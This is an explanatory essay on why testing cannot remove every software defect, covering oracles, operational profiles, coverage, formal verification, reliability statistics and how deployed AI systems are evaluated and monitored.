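# Why testing cannot remove every software defect, and how deployed AI systems are managed as a result

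## Faults, failures and what a test can tell you

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. Developers test to find defects before users do, and managers, customers and regulators use the results to help decide whether a product is fit for release. Testing finds many defects, and a program usually fails less often once its developers have fixed them. But testing almost never shows that no defects remain. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Nearly every program in use, including AI systems, therefore has undiscovered defects, and its operators have to manage the consequences while it is running.

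### Faults and failures

A *failure* occurs when a system does not do what it should. A *fault*, or defect, is something wrong in the system that can cause a failure under some conditions. In everyday speech, people call both "bugs", which obscures the fact that a fault can remain in a program for decades without causing a failure.

A programmer writes a short routine that checks whether a year is a leap year by testing only whether it is divisible by four. Microsoft explains in a note on leap-year bugs that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The routine is therefore wrong about 1900 and 2100, but right about every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, which was a leap year. A developer could test all 199 of those years, find no errors, and still ship a faulty program. The fault exists from the moment the programmer writes the line, but it causes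 a failure only when somebody enters a year like 1900.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls a fault active when it produces an error, meaning a wrong state somewhere in the system, and dormant until then. Many errors never affect the system's output. If a program wrongly calculates that 1900 had 366 days and then discards the result, no user sees a failure.

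Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel contains almost exactly this fault. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the mistake began in an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, where it made leap years easier to handle. Excel adopted it so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. The only lasting consequence is that Excel's day-of-the-week function returns wrong values for dates before 1 March 1900. Microsoft has deliberately left the fault in place because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day, which would do more damage than the wrong weekdays do. Windows Central reports that the fault is still in the current Microsoft 365 version.

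Whether Excel's behaviour counts as wrong depends on the *specification*, the statement of what a system should do. Excel is wrong about 1900 according to the calendar, but right if the requirement was to number dates as Lotus did. A specification can also be mistaken. If the specification for the leap-year routine had read "every fourth year", the routine would conform to it and still put a 29 February into 2100. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, because they say a system fails either when it departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

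### What a test consists of

A test consists of an input, a run and a judgement of the output. For the leap-year routine, the tester supplies 1900, runs the program, gets "yes", and compares that with the right answer.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts anything that can change a system's observable behaviour as part of the input. This includes the system's configuration, the contents of its database and the state of an attached device. Two runs may therefore be different tests even if someone types the same thing in both.

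Judging the output is often the hardest part of testing. A *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, such as a known answer, a rule, a person or another program. The term dates back to William Howden's work in 1978. Some oracles come from a formal specification and some from an earlier version of the same program. A crash needs hardly any oracle because it is almost always unwanted. Barr and colleagues note that when no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

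Many oracles are only partial, so they can catch some faults and miss others. Suppose a tester has no list of leap years but knows that the calendar repeats every 400 years, so any year and the year 400 later must get the same answer. The faulty routine always passes that check, because 400 is a multiple of four. A tester who knows instead that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years will catch the fault at once, because the routine counts 100.

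Oracles can also be wrong. A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will record a pass when the routine wrongly reports 1900 as one. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, wastes effort and makes a system look worse than it is.

A passed test shows only that the output satisfied the oracle for a particular input under particular conditions. Any broader conclusion needs further argument, for instance from reading the code or from statistics about how the tester chose the inputs. A failed test is more definite because it gives the developer a specific case in which the output and the oracle disagree, and one of the two needs correcting.

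### How often users meet the fault

The leap-year fault does no harm in a hotel booking system in 2026, because nobody is reserving a room for 2100. In a program for family historians, the same line of code would fail on one use in a hundred if one query in a hundred concerned the year 1900. A property registry with the fault would count one day too many for a 99-year lease signed in 2026, because the lease runs past February 2100.

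These cases differ in their *operational profile*, which is the set of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, did much to develop the idea. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the profile as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone service whose operations include answered voice calls with no pager, with a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones, at 0.17, and fax calls, at 0.15. A fault that broke every fax call would spoil 15 per cent of all uses, while a fault in an operation with a probability of 0.00001 would spoil at most one use in 100,000.

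The *failure rate*, the probability of failure per use or the number of failures per hour, therefore depends on both the program and its profile. In the definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which Roltsch (2025) quotes in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, software reliability is a probability that depends on the system's inputs and use as well as its defects. The inputs determine whether a run encounters those defects.

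Counting the inputs that a program gets wrong can therefore be very misleading. Suppose a second programmer improves the leap-year routine by adding the rule about century years but forgets the exception for multiples of 400. The original was wrong for three years in every 400, and the new version is wrong for only one, but that one is 2000. An engineer makes the same observation in a recollection on Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, saying that simple programs would handle 2000 correctly and only the half-corrected ones would fail.

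In a well-known study at IBM, Edward Adams traced failures in mainframe software to the faults that caused them. According to the summary in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001), about 2 per cent of the faults caused most of the failures, and a third caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. The data are old and come from one company's products, but they are a good reason not to read much into a bare count of bugs found or fixed.

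Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, describes a small experiment that changed the input profile but not the programs. AI coding agents had written many versions of a program that decides from radar points whether a missile is approaching, and researchers had tested them on points spread evenly over a square. The blogger repeated the million tests on four of the programs, using points that bunched towards the middle or an edge. The failure rate rose for three of them, by a factor of up to 3.9, and fell for a version written in Python. The direction of the change depended on the particular coding mistakes. By comparison, changing only the random seed, which gives fresh points with the same spread, moved the number of detected faults by 10 to 20 per cent. Four programs are a small sample, but they show that a failure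 rate measured on one mix of inputs need not hold for another.

### Residual risk

Whoever releases a program has to decide whether the remaining faults matter enough to delay it. *Residual risk* is the expected harm from failures that remain possible after testing and repair, and a simple product gives it:

**residual risk = number of uses × failure rate per use × harm per failure**

A service that is used 10 million times a day and fails once in a million uses will fail ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If each failure causes a customer $5 worth of annoyance, the residual risk is $50 a day and probably doesn't justify another month of testing, but it rises to $200,000 a day if each failure sends $20,000 to the wrong bank account.

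The multiplication assumes that the expected number of failures grows in direct proportion to use. Musa and Ackerman (1989) state this in *Quantifying Software Validation* for the simplest case, where neither the software nor its operational profile changes. They also model failures as a Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. On that model, a service averaging ten failures a day will have between seven and thirteen on nearly three days out of four. The probability of a day without any is e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, so the operator should expect one such day roughly every sixty years.

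Harm per failure is an average, so it can hide the few failures that cause most of the harm. Engineers usually sort failures into severity classes, calculate the risk for each class and add up the results. *Software Reliability Theory* gives catastrophic, major and minor as example classes, with severity measured by money, human life and property damage. Suppose that nine of the ten daily failures are misprinted dates costing $1 each and the tenth is a wrong payment of $1,000, for a total of $1,009. Fixing the misprints would remove 90 per cent of the failures but less than 1 per cent of the risk.

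People also go wrong by leaving out the number of uses. The British Post Office prosecuted or dismissed branch managers over missing money that the managers blamed on its accounting system, Horizon. In the later litigation, its barrister took one bug that had affected 16 branches, divided by about 3 million monthly branch accounts, and called the chance of its affecting any branch tiny, at roughly one in 190,000. The division is correct, but it gives a rate per monthly account, and over 3 million accounts that rate still means 16 affected branches. An earlier Shape of Code post on the case, discussing a calculation by the Post Office's expert, points out that a bug is thousands of times more likely to hit some branch than to hit one particular branch. The bug that affected 16 branches caused an average loss of £1,000 per branch. Some of the managers whom the Post Office prosecuted went to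 jail, which is hard to account for in a figure for harm per failure.

A program can be dependable without being free of faults. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

### AI models, AI systems and their tests before release

An *AI model* is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training to turn inputs, such as a written question, into useful outputs. An *AI system* is the model together with the prompts, tools, filters, servers and other software around it. Users interact with the system, and quite different systems can use the same model. For example, Anthropic released a single model in 2026 under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity,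 while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser safeguards. A test of how Mythos handles a dangerous biology request is therefore poor evidence of how Fable would handle it, even though the underlying model is the same.

Developers call a test of an AI model or system an *evaluation*, and it has the same parts as any other test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes giving the AI an input and then applying grading logic to the output. The grader, which may be ordinary code, another AI model or a person, is the test oracle, and it makes mistakes like any oracle. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where one grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it did not match "96.124991…". The score was 95 per cent after researchers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

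Before a release, makers run many such evaluations of what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's responses to harmful requests, some from real use and some written by people trying to break the safeguards. It also checked that the model kept to stricter limits with users under 18. Anthropic ran an automated assessment of Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with misuse, and customers with early access ran their own tests on its sister product, Fable 5.

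The companies do not present a clean test result as proof of reliability. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the release, OpenAI added a note warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give as one reason that most evaluations before release take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for what happens in real use. They conclude that operators need to keep measuring a system after release.

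Operators manage the defects that testing misses in three main ways. In *output validation*, a rule, program, model or person checks each output before the system shows it or acts on it. *Logging* records inputs, outputs and actions so that engineers can later work out what went wrong and whom it affected. *Sampling* means selecting some outputs for closer review, which can reveal unnoticed failures and, if the selection is random, provide an estimate of how often they happen.

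## Why no finite set of tests shows that a program is correct

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, based his remark about the presence and absence of bugs on a calculation. His university had a computer that, according to its documentation, could multiply any two 27-bit integers (whole numbers with 27 binary digits). Each number has 2²⁷ possible values, so testing this claim exhaustively would have required 2⁵⁴ multiplications, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. At some tens of microseconds each, they would have taken more than 10,000 years.

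Modern hardware could run every test in that example. A computer running a billion tests a second would finish in seven months, and a thousand such computers would need about five hours. But programs now work with longer numbers, and each extra binary digit of input doubles the number of tests. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers at that speed would take about 10²² years.

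Those figures are for a single operation. The output of a whole system also depends on its stored data and what it has done before. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, says that developers can test some small components exhaustively, but that a typical test of a whole system covers a vanishingly small share of the possible scenarios.

As Dijkstra noted, a multiplier performs only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so the buyer needs every possible multiplication to be right. The tester also checks only a negligible fraction, and that sample can easily miss a whole class of awkward cases.

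A program can pass a test and still fail on another input, however similar. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 39-tonne one, but as Jackson points out, software isn't continuous in this way. The half-corrected leap-year routine is right about all 399 years from 1601 to 1999 and wrong about 2000. For any finite list of tests, someone could write a program that looks up the right answers to those tests and returns nonsense for every other input. Tests that resemble real use can support an estimate of how often a program fails, but that is a weaker claim than correctness.

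The problem gets worse as programs get larger. Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N components has a probability p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly pᴺ. By this estimate, a program with a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, has only a 37 per cent chance of being correct. The formula assumes that faults in different components are independent, which they often aren't, but it shows why high confidence in each component may not be enough for a large program.

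### When a finite set of tests is enough

Dijkstra's rule has exceptions. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a fast computer can try them all in seconds. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, adds that tests can also complete a proof. The developer divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each class.

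For example, a developer might see from the code that a leap-year routine uses only the remainder after dividing the year by 400. The routine must then give the same answer for 2026 and 2426, so 400 tests, one for each remainder, are enough to check every year.

A sorting network compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order and swaps any two items that are the wrong way round. Mathematicians have proved that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers. A 16-item network that sorts all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones will therefore also sort 16 different numbers from any of their roughly 21 trillion possible orderings.

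In both examples, the tests rely on knowledge of how the program works inside. The same 400 tests would prove much less about a leap-year routine that nobody had read, because it might treat 2426 as a special case or give a wrong answer every thousandth time it ran. Dijkstra concluded that it is impossible to demonstrate convincingly that a "black box", a mechanism the tester can observe only from outside, is correct.

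### Why no program can check all other programs

Although reading the code helps a great deal, no automated checker can reliably decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

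The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible.

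Now suppose that somebody has built a checker that can tell whether any program is a correct leap-year program. It would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and any input i, and ask whether A halts on i.
2. Write a new program, T. When someone enters a year, T first runs A on i, discards the result, and then applies the correct leap-year rule.
3. If A halts on i, T is a correct leap-year program, though perhaps a slow one. If A runs forever, T never answers, so it is incorrect.
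4. Give the text of T to the checker. A verdict of "correct" means that A halts on i, and a verdict of "incorrect" means that it doesn't.

Nobody needs to run T, so it doesn't matter how long A takes. Turing showed that no program can answer the question in step 1 in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on leap years, and a similar construction works for other properties of behaviour.

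Rice's theorem also helps explain why Dijkstra's remark is lopsided. If a program gives a wrong answer for some input, and the tester can recognise wrong answers, the tester will eventually find one by trying more and more inputs and giving each run more and more time. But if there are no wrong answers, the search never reaches a point where the tester can stop and declare the program correct.

Turing's and Rice's results concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, but even a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Methods known as model checking explore the states of small systems, or of simplified models of larger ones, but they don't work for every program.

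Many particular programs can still be checked despite the theorem. A tool can reject all incorrect programs if it may also reject some correct ones. A programming language can forbid constructions that are hard to analyse. Or the developer can supply a proof with the program, so that the computer only has to check the proof.

### Knowing the right answer

Even a tester with unlimited time would need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is right. The difficulty of finding one is called the *oracle problem*. In the classic account, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer that nobody knew. Others produce so much output that nobody could check it all.

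If a program calculates the trillionth digit of pi, a tester can compare its early digits with a published table, but the table stops long before the trillionth. Weyuker discusses writing a second program independently and comparing the results. For pi, the second program could use a different formula. Agreement is good evidence but isn't conclusive, since two programmers can make the same mistake.

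Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. A tester would like an oracle to be both, but they say that in general it cannot be. A tool that only checks for crashes is complete but not sound, while the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" was not complete.

Better tools for generating test inputs don't remove this difficulty. Software can produce a million inputs overnight, but a person judging one output a minute would need more than eight working years to get through the results. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on oracles and related subjects from 1978 to 2012. Almost half concerned oracles based on formal specifications, while only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available. These counts depend on their search terms, but they suggest that much of the research assumes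 a formal specification, which Barr and colleagues observe most industrial testers don't have.

### Running every line

Since developers can't try every input, they often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a line that no test has run could contain a fault. High coverage is much less informative. The leap-year routine that only checks for divisibility by four is one line long, so a single test of 2024 covers all of it. Full coverage doesn't reveal that the programmer left out a rule, because coverage only measures code that exists.

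Full coverage can also miss a fault in code that is present. The newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark uses a function that finds the item before a given item in a list. A version in the language Python looks like this:

```
def item_before(items, x):
    if x not in items:
        return None
    return items[items.index(x) - 1]
```

A tester runs the function on the list 3, 5, 7. It correctly returns 3 as the item before 5, and "None" for 9, which isn't in the list. These two tests run every line and take both branches of the "if", so the coverage is 100 per cent. But neither test checks the item before 3. In that case, the function subtracts one from position zero and gets −1, which Python treats as the last position in the list. The function then wrongly returns 7, with no crash or warning.

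Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage predicts the ability of tests to find faults. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They then used a tool to make *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. They measured the effectiveness of each set by how many mutants it detected.

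Inozemtseva and Holmes found that, among sets of tests of the same size, the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was usually low to moderate. When they compared sets of different sizes, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But larger sets both cover more code and detect more mutants. Comparing only sets of the same size reduced the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one similar to what aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted effectiveness no better than counting the lines covered.

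The study has some weaknesses. The researchers assumed that any mutant the full set of tests missed was harmless, and so excluded up to 35 per cent of the mutants. Few of their random sets reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger effect.

Six years later, Holmes joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in criticizing the design in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers often write a test because some code has none, rather than picking a number of tests and drawing them at random. Trying to raise coverage is therefore one reason the set grows, and comparing only sets of equal size can hide part of the benefit of coverage. Chen and colleagues took 231 real faults in Java programs and selected tests one at a time, keeping each test that raised coverage. On average,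 these sets found the faults more often than random sets of the same size did.

That makes coverage a better guide to writing tests than the 2014 results suggest. Full coverage still isn't a sign that a program is correct, because many of the test sets that reached it in the 2020 experiment missed the fault. Sets that detected every detectable mutant missed it less often, although they were also larger.

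### Proving a program correct

In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra argued that a program has too many possible inputs for testing a sample of them to show that it is correct. He therefore proposed proving correctness from the program's text alone.

One of his examples is a program that finds the remainder when a whole number *a* is divided by a positive whole number *d*. The program starts with *r* equal to *a* and *s* equal to *d*. It doubles *s* until *s* is larger than *r*. Then it repeatedly halves *s*, subtracting *s* from *r* whenever *s* is no larger than *r*, until *s* is back to *d*. The final value of *r* is the remainder. To divide 100 by 7, the program doubles 7 until it reaches 112. It then halves 112 to 56, 28 and 14, subtracting each one, so *r* falls from 100 to 44, 16 and 2. The last halving gives 7, which is larger than 2, so the remainder is 2.

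One test shows that the program works for 100 and 7, but the proof covers every pair. Before each halving, *r* is at least zero and less than *s*. After the halving, *r* is less than twice the new *s*. If *r* is already less than *s*, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise *r* is between *s* and 2*s*, and subtracting *s* brings it below *s* again. So *r* is at least zero and less than *s* after every round. Each subtraction removes a multiple of *d*, which doesn't affect the remainder. At the end, *s* equals *d*, so *r* is less than *d* and must be the remainder.

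*Formal verification* applies this kind of reasoning to real software. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language, and a computer checks every step of the proof that the program meets the specification. The work can be tedious. Dijkstra said that the length of his proof about a two-line loop infuriated him.

The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow a formal specification of what it should do. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines and took about 11 person-years, according to Lin (2026) in *Paper Notes*. That is about 23 lines of proof and more than two hours of work for each line of C.

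CompCert's developers did something similar for a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, and they compiled each one with several compilers. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, it was probably wrong. This avoided the oracle problem, because nobody had to know what a random program should print. Yang's team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover, and six years of processor time turned up no wrong translation in the verified middle of the compiler.

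### What a proof leaves out

The errors in CompCert's unverified parts are typical, because every proof covers only a particular piece of software under particular assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the 600 lines written directly for the processor were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processors, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler. The start-up code, the handwritten processor code and cache management still rely on careful human review.

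In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in three verified systems, each designed to run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, but some of the bugs could still crash a server or make it return wrong results to its users.

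Dijkstra's remainder program shows how a program with a valid proof can fail when one of the proof's assumptions is false. His reasoning requires exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 2*a*, as he stated. Many programs use 32-bit integers that go no higher than 2,147,483,647 and, on many machines, wrap round to negative numbers beyond that. If such a program divides 2 billion by 7, *s* doubles until it passes the limit and becomes negative. A few doublings later it reaches zero. Since zero is never larger than *r*, the program keeps doubling it forever.

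Mistakes in the specification are harder to guard against, because a proof only shows that the program meets its specification. Jackson gives the example, which he says is simplified, of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software was supposed to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the specification required reverse thrust to stay off unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft slid across the water without its wheels turning. The software kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but a proof that the software met its specification would have succeeded.

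Small specifications can be wrong too. The newsletter essay's author repaired the list function by treating the last item as coming before the first, as the Python version already does. The author then wrote a formal rule for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The rule required the given item to be first whenever the answer matched the last item. A correct function breaks this rule on the list 4, 8, 5, 8, because the item before 5 is 8, which matches the last item, but 5 isn't first. Dafny therefore rejected the correct function, and the author noticed the mistake in the rule only while checking the essay for errors. Dafny also reported a possible failure on an empty list, although the list could never be empty at that point in the program.

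Testing remains useful even where proof is possible. An hour of testing may reveal a real bug, while an hour of work on a proof that takes a month may reveal very little. The proof can still be worth a month of work for a microkernel or a compiler that millions of people depend on.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. Language models can write them, and a proof checker will reject any that are invalid, so a model's failed attempts don't harm the final result. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made this argument in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), and he expected the main difficulty to move to writing the specification. Easier proofs would make it practical to verify much more software, but they wouldn't have helped at Warsaw.

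### Guaranteed safety for AI systems

Some researchers want to bring guarantees of this kind to AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

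Such a guarantee would cover situations that nobody had tested, but its weak point is the world model, which has to describe everything relevant to safety. The Warsaw software would count as safe under a model in which an aircraft's wheels always turn on landing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect and want them to account for uncertainty, but a model can only account for possibilities that it can represent. Engineers already have good equations for much of what matters when an AI system controls a chemical plant, but for a system that talks to millions of people, they would need a model of how people respond to what they read.

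Another objection is that much of what people want from AI has no formal specification. Nobody has defined mathematically what makes an answer helpful or advice to a grieving person tactful, so a verifier has nothing to prove. Supporters can reply that safety requires only limits on harm, not a definition of helpfulness, and that some limits are easy to state. For example, a company could prove that the payment software around an AI agent never spends more than $500 a day without a person's approval, even though it couldn't prove that the agent had hired a good plumber.

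## What failure-free tests and repeated repairs show about the failure rate

Testers can estimate how often a program fails even when nobody can prove that it is correct. This is easiest when the program doesn't change during testing, the inputs are chosen at random from its operational profile, and testers notice every failure. If they see no failures, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

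### The rule of three

A program that fails on a proportion *p* of its uses passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it fails once in 100 uses, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, but only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 100 uses, because a program that failed more often would be even less likely to pass them all.

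To find the limit for any number of tests, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*pn*). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three:

**upper limit on the failure rate per use, at 95 per cent confidence ≈ 3 / n**

The number of failure-free tests needed to support a claimed failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 divided by it for 99 per cent. A claim of no more than one failure per thousand uses therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free tests at 95 per cent confidence and 4,600 at 99 per cent. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the figure of 4,600, and adds that a claim of one failure in 10,000 would need 46,000 failure-free tests.

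The last column of this table applies the limit to a service that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A confidence of 95 per cent doesn't mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If every program a company writes fails slightly more than once in 100 uses, about one in twenty will pass 300 tests, and the claim will be false for all of those.

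A tester who sees one failure and leaves the program unchanged needs about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 3,000, to support the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. If a developer repairs the fault, the repaired program is different from the one that was tested.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The tests have to be independent. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions, so running 30 inputs a hundred times each counts as 30 tests, not 3,000. The limit is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

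The 3/*n* limit assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of clean tests provides any evidence about that kind.

The test inputs have to be representative of real use. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of input that makes up 2 per cent of real uses. A program could pass 3,000 tests and still fail on every one of those uses, which would make its overall failure rate about 2.1 per cent, or 21 times the limit.

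*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that discusses the international safety standard IEC 61508, applies the same conditions to software that has been in use for a long time. The version must not have changed, future conditions of use must match past ones, and someone must have detected every failure. The chapter concludes that these conditions rule out the method for most software, and that relaxing them slightly doesn't help, because a small change in inputs can cause a large change in behaviour.

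That conclusion is right for very strong claims but too strict for weak ones. If 2 per cent of uses change, the overall failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points. A rise that large would invalidate a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses, but would hardly matter to someone who only needs to know that a program works nine times out of ten.

### Even odds of running as long again

For systems that run continuously, testers count hours instead of uses. Littlewood calculates that showing a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours (about 14 months) with 99 per cent confidence would take roughly 46,000 hours of testing without a failure, or more than five years on one machine.

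In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how likely a program is to keep running, given that it hasn't failed so far. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it based on the tests. Their observer starts with no idea what the rate is, which one can represent with a *flat prior*, giving every possible failure rate the same weight.

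Suppose the program then runs for *t₀* hours without failing. A program with a failure rate of λ per hour had a probability of e^(−λ*t₀*) of doing that, so the observer now weights each possible rate by that amount. High rates lose nearly all their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over the new weights gives:

**probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

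After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one. It has a 91 per cent chance of running for another 100 hours, but only a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. To have a 99.9 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour job, it would first need to run for almost 10,000 hours without a failure.

This observer's flat prior gives a failure every second as much weight as a failure every year, though a good team has reason to expect better. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior beliefs matter, but they show how strong those beliefs would have to be. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and concludes that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed roughly that before the test began.

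A good track record doesn't easily justify such a belief. Suppose a development method has met its reliability target in all *n* projects that used it, and there is no other evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of missing the target.

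### One failure in a billion flights

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test an aircraft control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. With ten copies running around the clock, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take about 114 years.

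One failure is also too little evidence for a good estimate. By the rule of three, ten copies would have to run for about 340,000 years without failure to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence.

The target is reasonable given how much aircraft fly. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that averages one catastrophic failure per billion hours has about a one-in-ten chance of failing this way at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

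Simulation can shorten testing for systems that rarely make decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could reach the same standard in 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing a single copy would take more than a million years at a tenth of a second per test.

Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle limit the reliability that can be claimed from them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle overlooks a dangerous kind of failure, a billion more tests with the same oracle will not reduce that chance.

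Some software reaches very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell telephone exchanges in the United States met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from operating many exchanges for a long time, so nobody could have obtained it by testing before the first one went into service.

### Injuries, deaths and driverless cars

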